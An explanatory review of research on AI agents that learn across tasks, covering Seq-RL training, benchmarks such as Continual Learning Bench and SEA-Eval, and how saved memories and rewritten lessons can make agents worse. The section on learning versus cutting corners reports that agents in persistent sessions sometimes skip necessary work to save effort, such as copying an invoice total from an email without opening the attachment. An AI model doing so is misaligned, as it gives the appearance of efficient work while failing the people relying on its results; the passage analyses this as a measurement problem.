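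Froger and colleagues tested that idea on a language model. Their method, Seq-RL, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt and adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. They applied it to Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, using smartphone tasks like those in GAIA2 but with different simulated users. The training works as follows:

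1. The untrained version of the agent works through a series of tasks until its history exceeds roughly 100,000 tokens. The researchers save the whole state at that point. Only about a quarter of these early tasks succeed, so the history is full of the agent's mistakes. They call it the prefill, and the model is never rewarded for anything in it.
2. From each saved state, the model makes eight separate attempts at the next six tasks, without resets.
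3. Each task earns a reward of its own: r = 0.85 × success + 0.15 × partial credit. Success is 1 or 0, and the partial credit depends on how many of the required changes the agent made and how many harmful ones it added.
4. The reward used for training also looks ahead: R = 0.85 × r + 0.15 × the average r of the later tasks in the same attempt. An agent thus gains a little by leaving the phone and its notes in good order. For the sixth task, R is simply r.
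5. The training makes the text that the model produced in a task more likely if R was above the average for all attempts from the same saved state, and less likely if it was below.

The model learned far more from the same 9,600 tasks when it trained on them after a long history, with its average reward rising from 0.232 to 0.443. When it trained on them one at a time with resets, the reward rose only from 0.537 to 0.555, because the model could already do most of what it was going to learn.

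To find out which part of the method matters, the researchers trained further versions on the same tasks, some without the long history and some without the six-task sequences. The clearest results come from SWE-Bench Pro, although none of the training involved programming:

| Training of Muse Glimmer-30B | With resets | In sequence | Sequential gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 45.8 | 25.6 | −20.2 |
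| Single tasks | 46.3 | 24.4 | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6 | 41.3 | −6.3 |
| Six-task sequences, no long history | 47.6 | 36.9 | −10.7 |
| Seq-RL (both) | 48.0 | 42.0 | −6.0 |

Training on single tasks did not narrow the gap. Seq-RL raised the score in sequence by 16.4 points, while training on single tasks after a long history raised it by 15.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Almost all of the recovery in accuracy therefore came from exposure to long histories. The six-task sequences mainly reduced output, with Seq-RL using 21% to 41% less across the three sets of tasks than training on single tasks after a long history. The reward for later tasks may have helped slightly, but those results also lie within the margin of error. With equal amounts of data, Seq-RL took about 25,000 hours of processor time, compared with 19,000 for single tasks after a long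 history and 15,000 for single tasks alone.

Before the training, this smaller model checked its work much less when it handled issues in sequence, making 1.1 test calls per issue compared with 3.8 with resets. It also increasingly submitted empty patches, which explain roughly 30% of its decline over the sequence. After Seq-RL, it made 2.7 test calls per issue in sequence. Seq-RL also raised its success on physics problems in MemoryArena, a separate test of memory across linked sessions, from 35% to 55%, while training on single tasks lowered it to 25%.

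The evidence for Seq-RL comes mostly from the programming results, because the original model's gaps on GAIA2 (−3.5 points on Search and −1.7 on Execution) were already within the margin of error. Even on the programming tasks, the trained model solved 41.0% of issues in all three runs with resets but only 28.8% in all three runs in sequence. Froger and colleagues trained only one model, and its initial gap on SWE-Bench Pro was more than three times that of DeepSeek v4 Pro. The same training might help much less with a model such as Opus 4.6, which loses little on average but succeeds less consistently.

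## Do agents get better at a kind of task by repeating it?

An agent that processes invoices from the same suppliers every Friday could learn their habits, such as the plumber always sending photographs of handwritten invoices. A new employee would work faster and make fewer mistakes in March than in January. A falling error rate would not prove that the agent had improved too, since the later invoices may have been easier. If the error rate is low from the start, the agent may already have been good at invoices and learned nothing at the firm.

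### An early positive result

In *CLIN*, Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2023) showed that an agent with frozen weights could improve with practice. Their agent ran on GPT-4 in ScienceWorld, a text simulation with tasks such as boiling a liquid or growing a plant. After each attempt, the model rewrote a short list of lessons in fixed forms, such as "X is necessary to Y" and "X does not contribute to Y", adding "may" or "should" to show how certain each lesson was. The simulation restarted for each attempt, but the agent kept its list. The average score rose from 48.6 on the first attempt to 62.2 by the fifth. When the agent started with lessons condensed from ten other versions of the environment, it scored 52.7 on the first attempt and 69.5 by the last.

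Most of this improvement came from retrying one task in one environment, and the agent stopped as soon as it earned full marks. An agent with no memory might also score higher after five tries than after one if it could keep its first success, just as pass@5 is higher than pass@1. First attempts are cleaner evidence because the same agent faces the same task with and without its experience, a comparison that more recent benchmarks build on. Lessons from elsewhere raised the agent's first score by 4 points in an unfamiliar environment and by 13 points on a new task in a familiar environment.

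### Measuring gain

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) run an agent through a series of related tasks twice. In the stateful run it keeps its experience, and in the stateless run it starts every task fresh. If r<sub>t</sub> is the reward on task t, the gain is

g<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub>(stateful) − r<sub>t</sub>(stateless)

This is the same comparison as the sequential gap, but with rewards instead of success rates. A capable model earns more in both runs, so its prior ability cannot be mistaken for learning.

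Rewards come on different scales, so the researchers also divide the gain by the agent's headroom, the amount by which it could still improve on its stateless average:

normalised gain = (average stateful reward − average stateless reward) / (maximum reward − average stateless reward)

One job in the benchmark is to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products and reviews. Its tables have obscure names, and it stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries it used, and a wrong answer scores 0. For example, if an agent answers a question correctly with 3 queries when it has experience and 9 when it starts fresh, it scores 0.8 and 0.4, so the gain from experience on that question is 0.4.

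In the actual test, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 earned 22.05 points over the 40 questions, or 0.551 per question. When it started fresh each time, it earned 8.20 points, or 0.205 per question. The average gain was 0.346 and the headroom was 0.795 (1 − 0.205), so the normalised gain was 43.6%.

That percentage understates how much of the possible learning took place, because the maximum reward requires answering every question without exploratory queries, which even a perfect learner could not do on the first question. The formula also exaggerates declines for agents that already score near the maximum. If an agent's average falls from 0.95 to 0.85, its normalised gain is −200%.

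A system can also have a high gain and still perform badly. In a job that involves predicting patients' survival, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of the twelve systems tested and the lowest reward. Its predictions were worse than a simple guess based on the average patient, but they were even worse without the notepad. For this reason, the benchmark reports reward alongside gain.

### Six jobs to learn

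Most existing benchmarks would be poor tests of whether agents improve with repetition, because their makers choose varied, independent tasks. Asawa and colleagues instead built six jobs around patterns that an agent can discover only by doing the work. Two of the researchers checked each job. Two or three specialists in the relevant field then judged whether it was realistic, whether early tasks taught something useful for later ones, and whether an improvement would be visible.

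Some of what an agent learns also goes out of date, because the researchers change the database after question 20. They add a new price column beside the old one, split the dates of some reviews into separate year and month columns, and rename one table and remove some of its rows. An agent that relies on its earlier notes will then query the wrong tables or columns.

The highest average gain was 25.4%, from Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of the job in its context window. The totals for each job show that this average combines very different results:

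| Job | Tasks | What an agent can learn | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 12 | growth rates and the effect of prices | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 | table layouts and data formats | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | which channels exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Software repairs | 19 | where code and tests are | 23% |
| Patient survival | 20 | risk factors common to several studies | 7% |
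| Poker | 120 | the fixed habits of three opponents | 3% |

The gains for patient survival and poker are small enough to be due to chance. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it started each hand fresh, and only 23 more with experience. With experience, five of the twelve systems did worse in poker and seven did worse in patient survival. Specialists had confirmed that the survival studies shared a pattern an agent could learn, but no system found it. The agents received no scores between studies, so they had to notice for themselves when their predictions conflicted with new data.

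The researchers also distinguished stability, the gain on the first task after each change (such as a new opponent), from plasticity, the gain on the tasks that followed. Stability depends on older knowledge remaining useful. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so it mostly had to learn again after each change.

### Full history or a memory system?

Developers have built many systems that select what an agent remembers. Mem0 extracts facts from each step and retrieves the ten most relevant ones. ACE updates a playbook after every task, and the notepad system has the model edit its own notes. The harnesses Codex and Claude Code keep one conversation and compact it as it grows. The table shows each approach's normalised gain, with the cost of one run through all six jobs in brackets.

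| What the agent keeps | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% ($18.4) | 25.4% ($30.4) |
| Facts chosen by Mem0 | 20.2% ($18.3) | not tested |
| History compacted by Codex or Claude Code | 14.6% ($27.2) | 23.9% ($38.6) |
| ACE playbook | 8.6% ($62.8) | not tested |
| Notepad | 7.8% ($14.3) | 18.2% ($31.5) |

Keeping the full history worked better than most of the alternatives, although Mem0 matched it at the same cost. The cheapest system in the study, Gemini 3 Flash with its full history, gained 16.4% at $7.6 per run. Claude Opus 4.7 with its full history cost $49.6 and gained 19.5%, a smaller gain than that of the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

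These jobs have at most 120 tasks, but a year of invoices would not fit in any context window. Froger and colleagues also found that programming agents did worse with nearly all of their history in context, so the advantage of a full history probably depends on how much of it is relevant to the next task.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMemBench*, compared 15 memory methods and likewise found that models reading the full text were hard to beat. But DeepSeek-V3.2 recalled facts from a long text better with a keyword search than with the whole text in its context window. When later passages corrected earlier ones, none of the memory methods tested with the same model matched the full text. A firm whose suppliers often change their terms therefore has reason to prefer the full record while it still fits in the context window.

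The gains on individual jobs are less certain than the published margins of error imply. Asawa and colleagues averaged five stateful runs for every system except Codex, but they ran each stateless baseline only once and treated its score as exact. On the patient survival job, the five systems that used GPT-5.4 had stateless scores ranging from 0.38 to 1.38, although none had experience to draw on. The system with the lowest baseline showed the largest gain, and the one with the highest showed the largest loss. Much of the apparent difference in learning on that job may therefore be chance variation in the baselines.

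The models in this study date from early 2026. In July, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed twelve systems, with the same three in the lead and slightly different figures. Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6 with its full history were tied at an average gain of 24.1%.

### Token use as a sign of learning

An agent that already succeeds at nearly all its tasks can still learn to do them with less work, so *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracks how many tokens an agent uses as it repeats a task. The benchmark has 32 tasks in web browsers and on a local computer. In the series the paper reports most fully, an agent does one easy task three times and then two variants of it, such as the same task with a different search term or file name. Five agents did this series for 12 tasks. Codex used GPT-5.5, and the others used Claude Opus 4.6.

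| Agent | First try (thousand tokens) | Second try | Third try | Change, first to third | First variant | Second variant | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 79 | 64 | −68% | 96 | 140 | 95.0% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 94 | 100 | −60% | 172 | 105 | 91.7% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,059 | 1,119 | −41% | 869 | 898 | 96.7% |
| Hermes | 356 | 271 | 227 | −36% | 234 | 299 | 65.0% |
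| Codex | 129 | 116 | 115 | −10% | 107 | 158 | 85.0% |

GenericAgent and OpenClaw succeeded about equally often, but on one task OpenClaw used 31.2 times as many tokens. With repetition, GenericAgent's token use fell by 68%. OpenClaw's average fell by 41%, but its use hardly changed on the typical task, so some tasks must have come to need far fewer tokens. Jiang and colleagues describe OpenClaw's use as barely falling and call this "pseudo-evolution", which fits the typical task but not the average. Codex had little room to reduce its token use, since it used the fewest tokens of all on the first try.

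GenericAgent's win needs independent confirmation. *SEA-Eval* shares eight of its twelve authors with the paper that introduced GenericAgent, an agent designed to use few tokens, and token use is one of the benchmark's two main measures. *SEA-Eval* also reports a 15-minute limit per task for Hermes, Claude Code and Codex, but reports no such limit for GenericAgent or OpenClaw. The limit could have lowered the three agents' success rates and cut short the attempts that would have used the most tokens. GenericAgent's savings may still be real, and the 60% fall for Claude Code suggests that other designs can also produce large savings.

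### Learning or cutting corners?

Falling token use can mean that an agent has become more efficient or that it is skipping necessary work. If the invoice agent starts to finish in half as many rounds of its loop, it may have learned where each supplier prints the total, or it may have stopped opening the attachments and begun copying the amount from the email. Token use would fall in both cases, and agents in persistent sessions do sometimes skip necessary work to save effort.

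*SEA-Eval* does not show whether agents' success rates improve with repetition, because it gives only one figure per agent for the whole series. An agent that succeeded less often on the third try than on the first could have the same overall rate as one that improved. Evaluations should report success separately for each repetition, alongside the tokens used.

Testing an agent on variants of a task also helps show whether it has learned a method or only memorised an answer. An agent that has only memorised the answer will save no tokens on a variant, or will give the old answer and fail. GenericAgent used more tokens on the variants than on its third try at the original task, but fewer than on its first, so it had probably kept some of the method as well as the answer. The benchmark also inserts three unrelated tasks between the original and a variant. After these, GenericAgent's typical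 token use was still 29% lower than on its first try, while OpenClaw's was 22% higher. Jiang and colleagues found cases in which OpenClaw had only memorised answers.

A tester could also plant a case in which the shortcut gives the wrong result. For the invoice agent, this might be an email that mentions €1,400 but has an invoice for €1,900 attached. An agent that has learned the job will enter €1,900, however quickly it works. It should also slow down when a supplier changes its invoice layout, because the knowledge that made it fast no longer applies.

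Scoring in the database job includes part of this check. Saved queries count only if the answer is correct, so an agent that guesses to save effort gets no reward for a wrong answer. This makes it safer to treat efficiency as evidence of learning, because the score is less likely to reward carelessness.

### Do research agents learn across projects?

Research tasks leave more room for both kinds of improvement, because an agent can find a solution sooner or find a better one. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that build statistical and machine learning models. Each agent had 30 minutes per task to write code, run experiments, submit as many solutions as it liked and choose a final one. The tasks came in nine families of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic in different road networks. A persistent version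 of each agent kept its conversation and files from one task to the next within a family, and a reset version started every task fresh.

The researchers compared three results on a scale of 0 to 100: the quality of the first valid solution, the quality of the final one, and a search score. The search score is the quality of the best solution submitted so far, averaged over the whole 30 minutes and counted as zero until a valid solution arrived. The table shows the persistent agent's results minus the reset agent's.

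| Model | First solution | Search score | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better ones. The agents that kept their experience led by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline.

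Most of the advantage came from reaching a valid solution sooner. Kimi K3 reached its first one 9.2 minutes earlier when it kept its experience, which is 31% of the time available. With solutions worth about 70 points, having one for that much longer adds roughly 21 points to the search score, almost exactly the difference observed. When Qin and colleagues measured each run from its first valid solution and subtracted the quality of that solution, the persistent version of every agent did worse than the reset version. The agents had code and routines to reuse, but they showed no sign of having become better at improving a solution.

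A further experiment replaced the continuous session with written notes. Before each energy forecasting task, a fresh agent received notes from earlier tasks in the same family, notes from an unrelated family, or no notes. Relevant notes improved three models' first solutions by 2.6 to 5.9 points over unrelated notes, but slowed their search afterwards. Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. The final solutions of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 benefited about as much from unrelated notes as from relevant ones, so the content of the notes is unlikely to explain that benefit.

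Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6-Sol, the advantage in search score varied by up to 7.1 points, more than its average of 6.1. The larger effects for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are more reliable. The streams were also short. The advantage grew during the artificial tasks for every model except Sonnet 4.6, so longer streams might show more learning.

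### Remembering facts and gaining skill

A firm that tells its agent about a new tax rule in March expects it to apply the rule in April. This takes memory but no improvement in skill. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory and improvement in skill separately. Its knowledge tasks include rules that the agent learns once and must apply later without a reminder. Its capability tasks, such as programming and data analysis, require methods that the agent can practise on earlier tasks of the same type.

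Besides the usual *reset* before every task, each agent works under two other conditions. *Frozen* keeps its files and history but switches off any procedure for saving lessons. *Evolving* keeps the state and allows those procedures to run. Subtracting the reset score from the frozen score gives the benefit of keeping earlier work, before any deliberate attempt to learn from it. Averaged over the five agent harnesses tested with each model, the benefit in points out of 100 was:

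| Model | Knowledge tasks | Capability tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +15.0 | +2.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | +6.1 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +5.9 | +1.7 |

Keeping earlier work raised the knowledge score in all 15 combinations of model and harness, but raised the capability score in only nine. The gain on knowledge tasks partly follows from the test's design, because after a reset the agent has no way to know a rule it was given only once. That gain is still useful to a firm, but it resembles looking up information more than improving at a job.

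Allowing agents to save lessons seemed to help more on capability tasks, but differences as large as those reported can evidently arise without any saved lessons. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the evolving condition scored higher than the frozen one in all five harnesses, by 8.7 points on average. Two of those harnesses, OpenCode and DeepSeek Harness, had no procedure for saving lessons, so the two conditions should have been equivalent. Their scores were still 6.0 and 7.7 points higher in the evolving condition. Hermes could save lessons, and its score was 13.9 points higher, but the records show no change in its saved lessons. Chen and colleagues did not repeat their runs or hold the computing budget equal, and they present the differences as descriptive.

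The benchmark also separates learning from retrying. An agent could revise a rejected answer twice after receiving feedback, and about a quarter of the tasks that went to revision eventually passed. These passes raise an agent's score without showing that it will do better next time. To test whether it does, the benchmark ends each type of capability task with a problem the agent has not seen before. With GLM-5.3 in a harness called ZCode, the evolving condition scored 6.0 points higher than the frozen one across all capability tasks, but 0.2 points lower on these final problems.

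## Why can an agent's own saved lessons make it worse?

Suppose the invoice agent learns that the timber merchant bills delivery separately, and saves the lesson "add delivery to the total". The lesson is correct for the timber merchant. But if the agent later applies it to the plumber, whose totals already include delivery, it will count delivery twice on an invoice it would have entered correctly without the lesson.

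### Learning with frozen weights

After a task, an agent with frozen weights can save the raw episode, a record of everything it saw and did. It can also distil the episode into a short lesson or rewrite its own system prompt.

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods of this kind. ReasoningBank writes a lesson from each finished episode and, before a new task, retrieves the lesson whose original task looks most similar. GEPA reviews a batch of episodes and rewrites a strategy section in the system prompt. Meta-Harness has a programming agent edit the prompt, notes and control code, and it keeps an edit only if accuracy improves on a set of validation tasks.

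Saved lessons often help. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, IBM engineers tested them on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of tasks without lessons and 89.3% with all 191 lessons it had drawn from its own earlier episodes. When the engineers had it compress those lessons into twelve rules, it completed only 82.7%, because most of the benefit came from lessons about situations that had come up once. The weaker gpt-oss-120b completed 39.9% without lessons, 51.2% with all 199 of its lessons, and 55.4% with about 29 selected for each task.

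One of the lessons caused a failure by telling the agent to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it took the first page of five items for the last and missed the rest. Many episodes had produced this lesson independently, which the system treated as a sign of quality. An engineer fixed the lesson by hand, telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty.

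An average score can hide such failures behind a larger number of successes. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, therefore measured how often memory turned a failure into a success and, separately, how often it turned a success into a failure. They call the latter rate regression:

regression = probability of failure with memory, given success without it

The researchers examined 355 failures on tasks that DeepSeek V4 Flash had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judge model traced 184 of them (52%) to a saved item that the agent had followed. In 70 cases the item was wrong, in 41 it was valid but did not apply to the task, in 45 the agent misused it, and in 28 the memory held a better item. The other 171 failures had no visible link to memory, and some would probably have happened anyway. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed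 9.7% of the time on tasks that it had mostly solved before, so a regression rate is hard to interpret without this baseline.

### Agents imitate their past episodes

Raw episodes can mislead an agent too. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new request closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the mistake. If the agent then saves the new episode, it has two bad examples to copy.

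The researchers tested three agents: one that queried patient records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified attacks on a network. All three ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. Each started with the same 100 or 180 stored episodes and then followed one of four policies for adding more. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Episodes added to memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
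|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing new, and the difference was clear for two of them. To check whether errors in the stored episodes were the cause, the researchers had the driving agent retrieve the same episodes, but with its past outputs replaced by correct ones. It did better immediately, and when it saved everything, the difference grew as the run went on.

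Some stored episodes were also poor guides because they resembled the new request but the agent's output was quite different, a problem the researchers call misaligned experience replay. Deleting episodes that had repeatedly preceded poor results helped all three agents when results were judged against correct answers, and it raised the patient-records agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. The best policies therefore depend on correct answers, which an agent in real use often lacks.

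### Rewriting lessons again and again

Lessons drawn from correct answers can still make an agent worse if it keeps rewriting them. This is the main finding of *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies consolidation, in which a model rewrites records of past episodes into shorter general lessons. In one-pass consolidation, the model reads all the episodes before writing the lessons once. In streamed consolidation, it revises the lessons after every episode or small batch, as a deployed agent would.

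The clearest experiment used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 solved a set of 19 puzzles without any memory. It then went through the same puzzles repeatedly, receiving a correct solution each time and revising its lessons after each one. By the tenth round, it solved 10 of the 19. With lessons it had written in one pass from the same solutions, it still solved all or nearly all of them.

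Over ten repetitions of the experiment, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with streamed ones. The 14-point difference is well beyond chance but much smaller than the original one. The 100% starting point was probably inflated too, since the researchers had picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved.

A wider test that avoids most of this difficulty used the 33 puzzles GPT-5.4 had solved in at least five of ten runs without memory. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of streamed consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds. After the tenth round, it failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a puzzle would fail ten independent attempts only about once in a thousand times, so the lessons must have left GPT-5.4 unable to solve some puzzles.

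In other tests, lessons helped at first, but the gains shrank or reversed as more lessons were added. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 episodes but 20% of the time with lessons from 128, the same rate as with no memory. In ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined, in some cases below the score without memory.

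The researchers also gave four newer models full control over their memory in the OpenCode harness, so the models could inspect, correct and delete notes. The table shows accuracy in percent on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models ended below their peak. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. It is more reliable to compare each model's final score with its score without memory. On that comparison, two models ended 10 points lower, one ended level, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points higher. GPT-5.5 gained the least even at its peak, which was only one puzzle above its score without memory.

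A crowded context window does not explain the decline. Filling the prompt with up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

### Where the lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues read through the saved lessons and found three recurring faults.

**Wrong grouping.** The puzzles came in six types, and the model often merged lessons from different types into one. After one run of 190 updates, its memory held a single lesson: find a large frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. On a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour, the model looked for a frame and produced an empty grid. It failed all ten tests of that puzzle with the lesson and passed all ten without it. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, GPT-5-nano once merged 50 notes into one in a single update. After the merge, the largest model that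 used the notes completed 24 of 48 tasks, down from 37.

A rewritten lesson can keep its advice but lose the description of when it applies. In another ALFWorld run, an early set of notes told the agent to recognise the type of chore before choosing a plan. After 200 updates, 21 of the 38 notes began by telling it to light every target with the desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. The notes no longer included the useful point that cooling and cleaning take fewer steps than heating. The timber merchant's lesson would go wrong in the same way if a rewrite dropped the merchant's name.

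An agent's lessons can overfit when its tasks are too similar. When the puzzles were all of one type, the lessons became too specific, and the agent still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Similarly, an invoice agent that has seen only the timber merchant's invoices for a month could note where the total appears on that form as if the position were the same on invoices in general.

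To find out which part of the updating does the damage, the researchers changed what GPT-5.4 was allowed to do when it revised its lessons after each puzzle:

| What the model may do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Keep no memory | 38.6% |
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
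| Keep the raw solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Forbidding rewriting in place added 6.8 points, about as much as the usual variation between runs, and hiding the earlier lessons added another 20. These figures do not support the paper's claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging step. Old mistakes seem to do much of their harm by shaping later lessons. With updates after every eight puzzles, hiding the earlier lessons did not help, perhaps because mistakes had far fewer updates to spread through.

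### When the kind of work changes

A firm's agent usually does more than one kind of task over time, and what it learns from one kind can hurt its performance on another. To measure this, Chen and colleagues gave a Gemini 3.6 Flash agent training tasks in blocks of 50. Each block contained one type of task, and they didn't tell the agent when the type changed. After each block, they tested the agent on separate tasks of every type.

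Let A<sub>k</sub>(t) be the agent's accuracy on test tasks of type k after t training tasks. The block for type k ends at e<sub>k</sub>, and the whole stream ends at T. The measures are:

- plasticity, or how much the agent learns from a block: P<sub>k</sub> = A<sub>k</sub>(e<sub>k</sub>) − A<sub>k</sub>(0)
- interference, or the harm done before a type arrives: I<sub>k</sub> = the average of max(0, A<sub>k</sub>(0) − A<sub>k</sub>(t)) over the tests up to the start of its block
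- forgetting, or the loss after its block ends: F<sub>k</sub> = max(0, A<sub>k</sub>(e<sub>k</sub>) − A<sub>k</sub>(T))
- stability: S = −(average I<sub>k</sub> + average F<sub>k</sub>), where 0 is perfect

Asawa and colleagues used "stability" and "plasticity" for gains measured within a single job, so the two studies' figures are not comparable.

In the first of four streams, topic drift, the agent answered questions about three databases in turn. In workflow drift, it first handled requests with a missing detail, which it had to ask for, and then requests that were complete, where asking counted against it. Domain drift went from science experiments to complete requests to database questions. Compound drift went through two databases, then requests with missing details, then complete ones. Each cell below gives plasticity, stability and the final change from the starting accuracy, in percentage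 points averaged over the types.

| Stream | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.7 / −1.1 / +0.3 | 1.7 / −4.8 / −1.7 | −2.0 / −0.3 / −1.5 |
| Workflow | 8.5 / −4.8 / +4.5 | 11.0 / −6.5 / +4.5 | 3.8 / −0.5 / +4.8 |
| Domain | 1.1 / −0.4 / +2.6 | 4.7 / −2.4 / +6.2 | 4.2 / −3.1 / +1.6 |
| Compound | 3.1 / −1.4 / +2.8 | 7.5 / −3.3 / +5.8 | 2.9 / −4.4 / +0.8 |
| Average | 3.3 / −1.9 / +2.5 | 6.2 / −4.3 / +3.7 | 2.2 / −2.1 / +1.4 |

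GEPA's result on requests with missing details, in the workflow stream, shows how these measures are calculated. The agent's accuracy started at 53.8% and rose to 69.3% after 50 practice tasks of this type, a plasticity of 15.5 points. After it practised on 50 complete requests, its accuracy on requests with missing details fell to 56.3%. Forgetting was 13.0 points, which left only 2.5 points of the original gain. Interference does not apply because the agent practised this type first.

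A change in the agent's behaviour explains the fall. In the first block, the agent learned to ask for missing details, and it did so in 29.8% of test episodes. During the next block, GEPA rewrote the prompt to make the agent act without asking, and the share dropped to 11.2%. Both instructions were right for the tasks that produced them. ReasoningBank doesn't rewrite the prompt, but it had a similar problem because the two kinds of request were worded almost identically. By the end, the agent retrieved a lesson from the wrong kind of request in 52% of the test episodes with missing details.

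Interference can begin before the agent has seen any tasks of the affected type. After two blocks of database questions in the compound stream, GEPA's prompt required the agent to explore the available data first, and accuracy on requests with missing details had fallen 6.8 points below its starting level. When the next block arrived, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice into one, and a 4-point gain on one database disappeared. In the domain stream, GEPA happened to add new sections below the old ones instead, and showed no forgetting.

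Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods trade stability for plasticity. GEPA fits this description, but it also finished with the largest average improvement, so an unstable method can still be worth using. Meta-Harness looked stable in two streams mainly because its validation step rejected at least half of the proposed edits. The stability formula counts every drop and ignores every rise, so random variation alone would push the score below zero. Since the published table also gives no margins of error, differences of a point or two deserve little weight.

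Mixing the task types does not solve the problem. When the researchers shuffled the tasks in the compound stream, GEPA's final improvement fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because advice for all the types had to share the space in one prompt. A real mailbox is more like this shuffled stream than one grouped by task type.

For programming agents, Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025), in *SWE-Bench-CL*, proposed a related measure on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester repeats all earlier tasks after each new one. Forgetting on a task is the agent's best success rate up to the point where it finished that task, minus its success rate at the end of the series, and stability is 1 minus the average forgetting. An agent that never learns anything would score a perfect 1, so they combine stability with plasticity, here the average success rate on each task just after the agent has worked on it:

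CL-F1 = 2 × plasticity × stability / (plasticity + stability)

This measure is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either part is low. It leaves out interference before a task arrives. The paper proposes experiments with the measure but doesn't report full results for agents.

### Remedies

The best-supported remedy is to keep the raw episodes. In Zhang and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 51.6% of tasks without memory, 91.1% with a summary of each past episode in its context, and at most 75.3% with any of three methods that merge episodes into general lessons. There were exceptions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 on AppWorld, which did better with an ACE playbook (74%) than with all the episode summaries (66%). Raw records also eventually outgrow the context window.

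Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, combines the two by giving the agent short lessons, each linked to the episode it came from. It prompts the agent to check the episode when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another or comes from a failed task, and it never rewrites a lesson. Average scores over eight sets of tasks were 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links, while regression fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. The agent opened linked episodes in only 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones.

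Another remedy is to have the agent consolidate its lessons only when it decides to. Zhang and colleagues recommend this, but the evidence that a model can decide well is weak. Over ten runs, GPT-5.4 scored 49.0% when it could choose whether to consolidate after each puzzle and 43.2% when it had to. With batches of 8 or 32 puzzles, it did worse when it could choose. Batch size mattered more than choice. When the model had to consolidate 32 puzzles at a time, it scored 59.0%, probably because it can sort tasks into types more reliably when it sees many together. A firm could apply this by having its agent review a month of invoices at once instead of revising its notes every Friday.

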